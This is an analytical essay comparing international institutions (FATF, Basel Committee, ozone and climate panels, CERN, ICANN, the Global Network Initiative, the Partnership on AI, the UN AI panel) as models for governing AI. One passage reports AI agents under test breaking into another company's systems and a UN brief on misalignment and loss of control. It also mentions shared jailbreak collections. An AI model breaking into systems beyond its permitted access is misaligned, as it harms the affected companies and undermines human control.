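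Grey-listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, and Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate control variables, including versions and combinations of interest rates, credit ratings and exchange rates. An ordinary regression can't handle that many, so they used lasso, a method that penalises the size of each coefficient and sets most of them to zero. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to find those that best predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of grey-listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable either search had selected. The second search matters because leaving out a variable that predicts inflows only weakly can still bias the result if that variable strongly predicts grey-listing.

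| Type of inflow | Estimated fall, as % of quarterly GDP | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All capital | 7.6 | 4.6 to 10.5 |
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Shares and bonds | 2.9 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Other, including bank loans | 3.6 | 2.2 to 4.9 |

A fall of 7.6% of one quarter's GDP is about 1.9% of a year's GDP, which is still a very large effect for a list with no formal penalties. One in four of the emerging and developing economies in the IMF's data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

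Some caution is needed because the estimate covers the three quarters before the announcement as well as the three after, so it may partly reflect investors anticipating the listing or other problems at the time. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the window to one quarter on either side, the estimate fell to 4.8%, and with four quarters it rose to 8.2%. Quarters close to a listing also made up only about 0.7% of the data.

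Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect with data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. Bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden drop on the date of publication, which slower economic trouble shouldn't cause, and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When countries left the list, they regained only 40–70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks take longer to rebuild a relationship than to end one.

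Others doubt that listing has a general effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the market explanation, and they later reworked Morse's analysis of bank lending. The original sample included only 10 of the 47 listed countries because data for the control variables were missing. When they included all 47 and removed the controls, the estimated fall in lending shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. There was also no significant effect on lending, investment or World Bank aid under a newer method that allows for countries joining the list at different times.

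That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the confidence interval for quarterly bank lending ran from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which doesn't rule out Morse's figure. Their interviews with people who help banks screen customers are more persuasive. Banks consult hundreds of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, so they have less need for a crude judgement about a whole country.

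Grey-listing probably reduces inflows, at least in open emerging economies, but by much less than the IMF estimate suggests. Governments may be reacting to what they fear banks will do. That fear can be enough to get a law passed, although the threat could weaken if enough countries ignored it without consequence.

### Laws on paper, and who pays for them

The FATF has had more success getting countries to pass laws than getting those laws to work. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of countries comply or largely comply with the instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaks such as the Panama Papers revealed banks and law firms routinely breaking the rules, and field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers properly, with those in rich countries among the worst. The FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025,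 puts more weight on whether the laws work. But this is harder to check than whether a law exists, because nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder.

Much of the burden has fallen on people with little to do with crime. A bank may find it cheapest to leave a small, risky country altogether. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, Morse said, and Vanuatu and Nauru each lost all of theirs for a time, though tighter rules on bank capital also played a part. Critics such as Al-Jarani, in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*, object to the burden on poor countries. The FATF also hurt charities by originally describing non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, which gave some governments an excuse to restrict them and made banks reluctant to serve them. It dropped that description in 2016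 and has since told governments to target only the charities at real risk.

Powerful countries have faced less pressure. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law on the subject in 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it.

### Bank capital rules without a treaty

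The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards have no legal force until its members put them into their own law. The most important ones require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. If a bank must hold capital worth 7% of its risk-weighted assets, €1 billion of loans with a weight of 100% requires €70 million. If the bank's own model gives those loans a weight of 50%, the bank needs €35 million.

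Every country would like its competitors' banks to hold more capital. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, overcame this conflict of interest partly because two governments controlled access to markets that foreign banks needed. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on capital rules and made clear that they might apply them to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks held much less capital, then joined a wider agreement.

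Since 2012 members have also assessed each other's rules and published the grades. In 2014 the Committee rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, partly because of an exception that let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses. The EU kept most of its exceptions. Even when countries adopt the same rules, banks can get different results. When the Committee asked large banks in 2013 to assess the same hypothetical loans, differences in their models were enough to move a 10% capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points, though most banks were within one.

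The final part of the international banking rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis was due to take effect in January 2023. The EU applied most of it two years late and then postponed the section on trading, while Britain delayed its version until 2027. Both cited uncertainty about the United States, where regulators had proposed rules in 2023 that banks fiercely opposed. Three years after the deadline, the United States still had no final rule, and although no one had withdrawn from the agreement, each party was waiting for the others.

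### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues (2023) propose that an international organisation certify each country's regulator of civilian AI, an idea that borrows from both ICAO and the FATF. Certified countries would pass laws banning imports of products containing AI from uncertified countries and exports to them of important inputs such as specialised chips. The trade penalty would be explicit, whereas the FATF leaves the penalty to banks.

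Imagine that an international organisation audits AI regulation in a mid-sized country with one frontier developer. The auditors find that the country requires safety tests, but its regulator has four employees and no right to enter a data centre. Given a year to fix this, the government passes a law granting the right of entry but hires nobody. If the organisation checked only legislation, it would now certify the country, much as governments have satisfied the FATF with laws they barely enforce. Suppose instead that it tests what the regulator can do, and therefore refuses to certify the country.

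The chip ban would not harm the country until its developer needed newer chips to keep up. The chips the developer already owns would still work, and on the assumptions used earlier for H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

Losing foreign customers might hurt sooner. Other governments could tell cloud companies and payment firms to stop dealing with the developer, but would find it much harder to identify a car part designed with the model's help, or an online service that used the model through a company in a third country. If the developer published the model's weights, there would be little left to ban. The strongest pressure might come from exporters inside the country who had built the model into their products and wanted the certificate back.

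The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how large the penalty must be. If a trade ban costs a discovered cheat an extra c per period, cooperation survives when

**δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + c).**

With the original payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and δ at 0.9, a ban that lowers a cheating country's payoff by 1 per period raises the longest tolerable delay in detecting cheating from six periods to eight. If the temptation T is 9, the delay can be only two periods without a ban. To restore it to six, the ban must lower the payoff by about 3.3 per period, more than the 3 a country earns by complying. A ban that severe would probably also hurt the countries imposing it, and each would be tempted to leave enforcement to the others.

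### Agreed standards, closed markets and willing powers

ICAO could audit regulators because governments broadly agreed on what a competent one does. There is no such agreement yet for AI regulators. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recommends common standards and codes of conduct modelled on those of ICAO and the FATF, an approach that would also suit a company selling AI in many countries. But even if governments agree that standards are needed, they must still decide how strict to make them. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders from stealing a model. An auditor would have had to either require that level and fail every country with a frontier developer, or accept less and certify countries whose models a criminal gang could steal.

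Market access is a more promising lever. The EU's AI Act already sets conditions for selling AI in Europe, and a few suppliers control the most advanced chips. But a chip ban gives the target country a reason to build its own supply, and a large country can afford to try. The 737 MAX case suggests that members would also need the right to reject a particular product even when its home country was certified. They could block a model that runs on a company's servers, but no one can withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

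The major powers accept audits from ICAO and evaluations from the FATF, but most proposals for AI inspection cannot take such acceptance for granted. They may accept them partly because a bad result does them so little harm. An AI certificate would be worth something only if the United States and China could lose it. In principle, the other members could punish even the United States by withholding chips, since Taiwan uses Dutch machines to manufacture most of the advanced chips that American companies design. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and would be very unlikely to stop shipments because a foreign auditor had found that an American regulator had too few staff.

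## Shared science: the ozone and climate panels, CERN and the UN panel on AI

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and governments are unlikely to agree on one for AI while they disagree about what the technology can do. Scientists from many countries could help settle that disagreement by assessing the evidence together or by doing the research together. Both approaches have been tried in other fields, where how governments responded to the science depended heavily on who would have to pay for acting on it.

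### Engineers and the ozone layer

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, thinned drastically over Antarctica every spring. The likely cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed the cause. Under its modest first terms, rich countries would halve their use of five CFCs by about 1998 and freeze their use of halons, related chemicals common in fire extinguishers.

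The protocol requires its members to review these limits at least every four years, and three expert panels prepare the evidence. One studies the atmosphere and another the effects on health and the environment. The third, on technology and economics, works through committees on particular uses such as refrigeration. In these committees, company engineers, officials and academics work out whether an industry can do without a chemical, how soon, and at what cost.

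Companies had good reasons to send capable people to the ozone technology panels. Electronics makers such as AT&T used CFCs to clean circuit boards but made no money from CFC sales, so their engineers wanted substitutes that regulators and customers would accept. In 1989 the first technology assessment concluded that industry could end nearly all CFC use by 2000. Governments adopted that date in 1990, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives the panels much of the credit for these tighter deadlines.

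Countries where most people did not yet own a refrigerator needed more than scientific evidence to join the Montreal Protocol. Its ban on trading CFCs with non-members put pressure on them to join, and developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years to comply. China and India still held out until rich members agreed in 1990 to a fund that would pay the extra cost of converting factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

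According to the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it bans, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Barrett's doubt that the protocol changed much applies better to the first cuts in rich countries than to developing countries, where CFC use was growing when the fund began paying for conversions.

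The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. The scientists did not need China's permission to take these measurements, because the air had drifted abroad. AI training gives outsiders no comparable evidence of what a developer is building.

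The ozone problem was also easier because the largest CFC producer, DuPont, could sell the substitutes. An AI developer has no equivalent product if governments restrict its best model. But the ozone panels' practice of using engineers from customers as well as producers could still work for AI. Banks and hospitals that run AI systems want them to be reliable and have no frontier model to sell, so their staff could help judge which safeguards work.

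### Agreed science and disputed action on climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published research rather than doing its own. Volunteer scientists review work on the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Governments approve an outline and nominate experts, and an elected group of scientists chooses most of the authors from these nominees. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. In the last cycle, the volume on physical science had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments.

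Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and every sentence needs consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, which makes it difficult for governments to insert false claims. Governments can still remove accurate material, as they did in Berlin in 2014 with figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which has far fewer readers.

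A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science in later negotiations. But requiring approval slows the process. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for developing countries puts the cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

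Some decisions do follow from the reports. The first, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992. After the 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the country's long-term target, and in 2019 Parliament adopted their recommendation of net-zero emissions by 2050. But agreement on the science can commit governments to little. Two months after approving the 2018 report's summary, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

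Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but its reports could not remove countries' incentive to leave the cost of cutting emissions to others. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, whereas replacing fossil fuels affects most of the economy. The Montreal Protocol also imposed trade penalties on countries that stayed out, and the UN climate treaties contain none.

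### What CERN's members share

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, runs its own experiments. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953. The convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of all member contributions.

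This arrangement suits particle physics because accelerators are too expensive for most countries and the discoveries have little immediate commercial value. Even the United States abandoned its own giant collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, and later helped pay for CERN's. Politics still limits cooperation. CERN ended its agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

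In 2023, Microsoft brought together specialists on CERN, the IPCC and similar bodies, and concluded that people should focus more on which functions AI needs than on which institution to copy. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a "CERN for AI", because the phrase refers to at least three different projects.

The most modest is shared computing. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, compared a plan for AI "gigafactories" to CERN. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips for scientists and companies to use. The plan is partly industrial policy, since one aim is to help Europe catch up, but it would also give university researchers an alternative to the few American cloud companies they otherwise depend on. 100,000 H100 chips could complete a frontier-scale training run in about a month, so a shared facility could produce a frontier model if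 its members let one user have all of it.

A second version would share safety research, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed. The results would be useful to every developer, and publishing most of them would give away little commercial advantage. But companies own the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them. Researchers could study models with public weights, but they might miss behaviour that appears only in stronger ones. A joint laboratory would therefore need access agreements with companies. If it hired their best safety staff, those companies could become less careful.

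The most ambitious version is a single joint project to build frontier AI, usually with a ban on similar work elsewhere. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors usually meant less danger, which supports the idea. But without a ban, existing companies could carry on with their own work, and the joint project would be one more competitor. Enforcing a ban would require inspectors who can find secret training, so the project would face the same problems as an IAEA for AI.

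The project would also have to abandon CERN's openness, because publishing a dangerous model would defeat the purpose. Defenders answer that it could publish its safety findings and keep the weights secret. That is reasonable, but members would have to trust whoever controlled the weights. Voting is another obstacle, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and would be very unlikely to accept one vote among many. Weighted votes, like those at the International Monetary Fund, might persuade it to join, but China might then see the project as American.

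Money is less of an obstacle than it looks. When governments consider something urgent, they can find sums as large as the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, which equals roughly forty years of members' contributions to CERN. But they may not be able to spend the money quickly enough. CERN's council approved its largest collider in 1994, and the first beam did not circulate until 2008.

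### The UN panel on AI

Assessing AI research together is much easier than building AI together, and governments have begun to do it. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 promised a scientific panel, and the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the panel. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They must produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add shorter briefs.

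The secretary-general proposed the panel's 40 members after three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The United States demanded a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. Newsday reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". The United States cannot veto the panel's findings, but most of the companies whose cooperation the panel needs are American.

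Governments had also argued over the panel's independence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted the panel protected from big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Experience with the ozone committees suggests that this could be useful as well as risky, if the panel has clear rules on conflicts of interest. The resolution that created the panel did not specify how it should adopt its rules.

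On 1 July 2026, less than four months after first meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but it may arrive too late. AI's abilities are growing faster than scientists' means of measuring them, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025.

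The panel acknowledged the limits of its findings. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company codes, and found little evidence about which of them work. The General Assembly had also excluded military AI from its mandate. This is a large omission, since military advantage is one of the main reasons governments hesitate to limit AI.

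In an early criticism of the report, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that it defined AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, and warned that policies based on the definition would also leave them out. The report says elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm from AI-driven persuasion, so the omission is more a fault of the definition than of the whole analysis.

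The dispute grew sharper when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examined an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, and made no recommendations. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones.

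Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the brief treated a company's failure of security and oversight as a puzzle about the model. They argued that legal liability was already reason enough to act, without relying on a disputed theory of catastrophe. The press release accompanying the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), acknowledged that basic cybersecurity had been lacking but gave more weight to training methods that can lead agents to pursue goals of their own. The two explanations are compatible, but the emphasis matters even in a document that makes no recommendations, because blaming training methods directs governments towards research on training, while blaming the company directs them towards the courts.

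By November, the panel had published a second brief, on how countries can build their ability to use AI. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a page from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), the panel found that countries can benefit without developing frontier models, and that tests written with native speakers help them check how well a system works in their own languages. Most UN members may find this more useful than further warnings about AI agents they cannot inspect.

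### The International AI Safety Report

The UN panel followed an earlier attempt at an IPCC for AI. In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, backed an international report on the science of AI safety, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations could comment on drafts, but the writers decided the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the report's staff.

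The *International AI Safety Report* covers general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks, whereas the UN panel also deals with subjects such as farming and schools. The two overlap in people and content. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's preliminary report cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main points, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

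| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Every six to seven years | Every year | About once a year so far |
| Faster publications | Special reports, which still take years | Thematic briefs | Short updates between editions |
| Government control of the text | Approval of the summary line by line | None | Comments from advisers, no approval |
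| Access to company data | Rarely essential, as most climate data are public | What companies disclose | What companies disclose |

AI assessments have to be quick. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks three to eight times longer with each annual report, and more than a thousand times longer after six years. Even a yearly report can fall behind. In January 2025, Bengio had to add a note about OpenAI's o3 model because its test results came out after the authors had finished writing.

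Faster reports get less scrutiny and less political commitment. The UN panel released its first brief unedited about two months after the incident, and briefs get less scientific review than annual reports. No government has approved either AI report line by line, so any government can disown the findings without contradicting itself. The faster approach may still be better, because under the IPCC's procedure the United States could block sentences in the summary rather than just vote against the panel's members.

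Neither AI report is written with the access needed to check companies' claims. Climate scientists can use public satellites and weather stations, but much of the evidence about frontier models sits inside the companies that build them. Without a right to demand this evidence, a panel can explain what companies have published and point out what is missing.

### Has either report changed a decision?

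There is no clear case yet of a government changing a law, or a company withholding a model, because of either report. The *International AI Safety Report* has had a modest influence on research. In 2025 scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, used it as a starting point for the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. Many of those scientists might have chosen similar priorities anyway.

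The UN panel has attracted attention quickly. Its preliminary report went to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, within a week of publication, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the first brief appeared. In October, Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission discussed the brief's warning in *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026). None of this shows that a government did anything differently, though it would be unfair to expect much after five months, since the climate convention came two years after the IPCC's first report.

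More time may not be enough if the panel leaves the practical questions to others. An annual survey of the evidence could not have settled within days whether to withdraw Fable 5, but a prior agreement on which test results should stop a release might have helped. The engineers on the ozone panels gave governments practical answers of this kind by working out which chemicals each industry could give up and by when. The UN panel could similarly set out what different safety thresholds would catch, what they would miss and what they would cost, without prescribing policy.

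## Bodies that companies, governments and civil society run together

The UN panel has no right to demand evidence from AI companies. Companies might provide more of it to a multi-stakeholder body, because they would share in its decisions with civil society and often governments. Such bodies have run the internet's core systems for decades, so people who want one for AI often start with that example.

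### Internet names and technical standards

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, manages the master list that tells computers where to find .com, .org and every other ending. A council of non-commercial users, domain-name sellers and other businesses develops the rules for endings such as .com. More than 180 governments advise the board but choose none of its 16 voting members. The board needs a 60% vote to reject advice to which no government formally objects.

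ICANN also has contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names, and it can cancel them. In 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to an investment firm for $1.135 billion. Charities with .org addresses protested, California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse, and in April 2020 ICANN's board blocked the sale.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards, such as the one for encrypting web traffic. It has no formal members and does not vote on decisions. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, though employers pay many of them to do so. The chair declares "rough consensus" once the group has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree. In 2016, for example, an association of American financial companies asked the group drafting a new encryption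 standard to keep an older method that helped banks monitor traffic in their own data centres. The group refused because the method was less secure. A European standards body later published a variant that allowed this monitoring.

These arrangements hold mainly because everyone gains from a single network. A country that set up its own list of domain names would cut its users off from sites elsewhere or send them to the wrong ones. The incentives are the same as in the earlier game about incident-report formats. A limit on AI training lacks this incentive, because a developer that exceeded it would not be cut off from a network. Even for the internet, agreement is limited, since China uses the same system of names as everyone else but still blocks foreign websites.

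Even a useful standard can spread slowly if early adopters gain little. The IETF published the first version of IPv6 in 1995 because the internet was running out of addresses. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected over IPv6, partly because anyone who switched still needed an old-style address to reach everyone who hadn't.

Until October 2016, the US Commerce Department had to approve every change to ICANN's master list. The approvals were routine, but other governments disliked the arrangement. The United States gave up this role on condition that no government-led organisation took it over. Groups representing companies, users and governments gained the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. Daily operations hardly changed, and ICANN is still subject to Californian law, as the .org case showed. In 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disconnect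 Russia's country endings. The refusal would have looked less independent if the Commerce Department had still been approving changes to the list.

### MSI Integrity's study of 40 initiatives

Most multi-stakeholder bodies have no network to offer. Since the 1990s, companies and campaigners have founded dozens of them to deal with problems such as unsafe factories and abuses around mines. MSI Integrity, a non-profit, studied these bodies for ten years before publishing *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which examined 40 that set international standards affecting human rights. All 40 had a governing body with several kinds of member and a way to assure the public that companies complied, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* assessed what their standards covered, how the bodies checked compliance and handled complaints, and what evidence there was of their effects.

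It concluded that the experiment had failed. The initiatives mostly gave companies more influence than they gave the people whose rights were at stake, few of whom sat on governing bodies. Their complaints procedures rarely gave victims an effective remedy, and their monitoring often missed abuses. In 2012, for example, a garment factory in Karachi burned down weeks after passing an audit against one multi-stakeholder standard, killing more than 250 people. According to the summary quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, such bodies can still be "important and necessary venues for learning, dialogue, and trust-building".

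The study provides stronger evidence about the initiatives' design than about their effects. It did not compare similar companies inside and outside the initiatives, so it can show that evidence of protection is scarce but not how companies would have behaved without them. A reply in the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* series, titled "Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast", pointed out that the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests had exposed fatal weaknesses in governments too. That matters because MSI Integrity's main remedy was more effective regulation, and many of the initiatives existed to make up for the lack of it.

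Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), a randomised trial in 84 Bangladeshi garment factories, provides better evidence for private enforcement. Foreign clothing companies pressed some of the factories to set up the safety committees that Bangladeshi law already required. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no detectable harm to wages or employment. The trial shows that private checks can change conduct when the checkers are also the customers, but it is not evidence for shared governance, because companies alone ran the programme.

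### The Global Network Initiative

The closest older parallel to an AI body is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose member technology companies undergo outside assessments. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities data that helped them jail a journalist. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship.

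Every few years, each company picks an assessor from a list approved by GNI's board. The assessor reads internal policies, interviews staff and examines a sample of real government demands. The board, whose seats companies share with the other groups, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and improving over time.

Every company assessed in the first three rounds passed. As with treaties, that could mean the companies behaved well or that the test was easy. Assessors could not see some important conduct. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left in October 2013 because American secrecy law prevented companies from telling even their GNI partners about some surveillance demands. In August 2018 journalists reported that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Google dropped the project after its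 employees protested, and passed its next assessment.

Defenders can fairly point out that Google never launched the product and that its GNI promises gave critics a standard to judge it by. But leaks and staff pressure, rather than the assessments, stopped the launch. AI assessors could face the same difficulty, because developers would keep unreleased models secret and governments might classify tests involving weapons.

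### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140 partners, including OpenAI, the BBC, the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF and South Korea's AI safety institute. Anthropic and the big Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies provide 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropists the rest.

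Baidu, the only large Chinese company to have joined PAI, left in 2020 after less than two years, reportedly because of the cost. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the same year because it saw no sign that PAI had changed its corporate members' behaviour, and because it wanted to ban kinds of facial recognition that PAI was unlikely to oppose outright.

PAI launched a public database of AI incidents in 2020, which now holds more than 1,000 reports, and has written guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models. There is limited evidence that this work has changed behaviour, and most of it comes from PAI itself. PAI's *Progress Through Partnership* notes that Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on hiring people to label data, and that Meta cited its publication guidelines when releasing a model. DeepMind's decision is the better example of changed behaviour, though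 the company might have improved its practices anyway. PAI also credits its 2019 partners' meeting with inspiring a coalition that develops labels showing where images and videos come from.

Partnership on AI (PAI) has recently begun to measure what developers do. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers inform the public about the effects of their models, and rated the progress of the leading developers and of the others.

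| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use models | Significant | "Limited" in one table, "moderate" in another |
| Supporting research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists 13 developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a company cannot avoid scrutiny by staying out of PAI. Seven of the 13 are PAI partners, but the ratings do not show whether partnership made them more open.

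Another comparison suggests that it made little difference. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. IBM and Meta are both founders of PAI, but IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Meta's score fell by half from the previous year. The average fell from 58 to 40, although new indicators make the two years hard to compare.

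In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public hub where organisations will describe their work on responsible AI, and an annual report on whether those efforts work. If the report can show effects, it will address Access Now's complaint better than more guidance would. But the organisations will choose what to submit, and PAI depends on companies for about half its money.

### The Global Partnership on AI

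Governments had the final say in the similarly named Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Canada and France launched it in June 2020 with 12 other countries and the EU, after scaling back their earlier idea of an intergovernmental panel. Experts from universities, companies and civil society worked on responsible AI, data, jobs and innovation, and were supposed to turn shared principles into practical projects. The OECD hosted the secretariat.

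GPAI had little money of its own. Canada and France paid for the centres in Montreal and Paris that supported its experts, most of whom were volunteers. GPAI also had no right to obtain data. In 2021 one of its groups proposed working with social media companies to study whether recommendation systems drew users towards harmful material, but the companies held the necessary data and could decline. Membership was also limited, because existing members decided which countries could join. China never joined, and Senegal was the only member in sub-Saharan Africa.

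GPAI produced many reports, but few had a visible effect on policy. One possible exception is a 2023 proposal by members of its responsible AI group that developers should not be allowed to release a model without providing a way to detect the text it generates. The EU's AI Act later required developers to make generated content detectable where technically feasible. Others had been calling for similar rules, so it is hard to tell how much the group influenced the Act.

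In July 2024, GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI, bringing together 44 countries under the GPAI name. The merger gave the experts a more stable institutional base and ended some duplication. It also made the partnership look more like a programme of an intergovernmental organisation. China is still not a member in 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Only companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it is an industry association rather than a multi-stakeholder body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, days after making voluntary safety promises at the White House. The forum announced Amazon and Meta as members the following year. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and is committed to safety. The six members listed on the forum's *Membership* page in 2025 did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

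The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports and funds safety research, but its most distinctive work is confidential. In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so members benefit from warning each other and give up little by doing so.

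Sharing news of a dangerous capability is harder, because it can reveal how far ahead a company is. Sharing it early might shorten the lag that makes pacing difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The Forum says members have exchanged all three kinds of information and that this helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot tell how early the warnings came or what anyone did about them.

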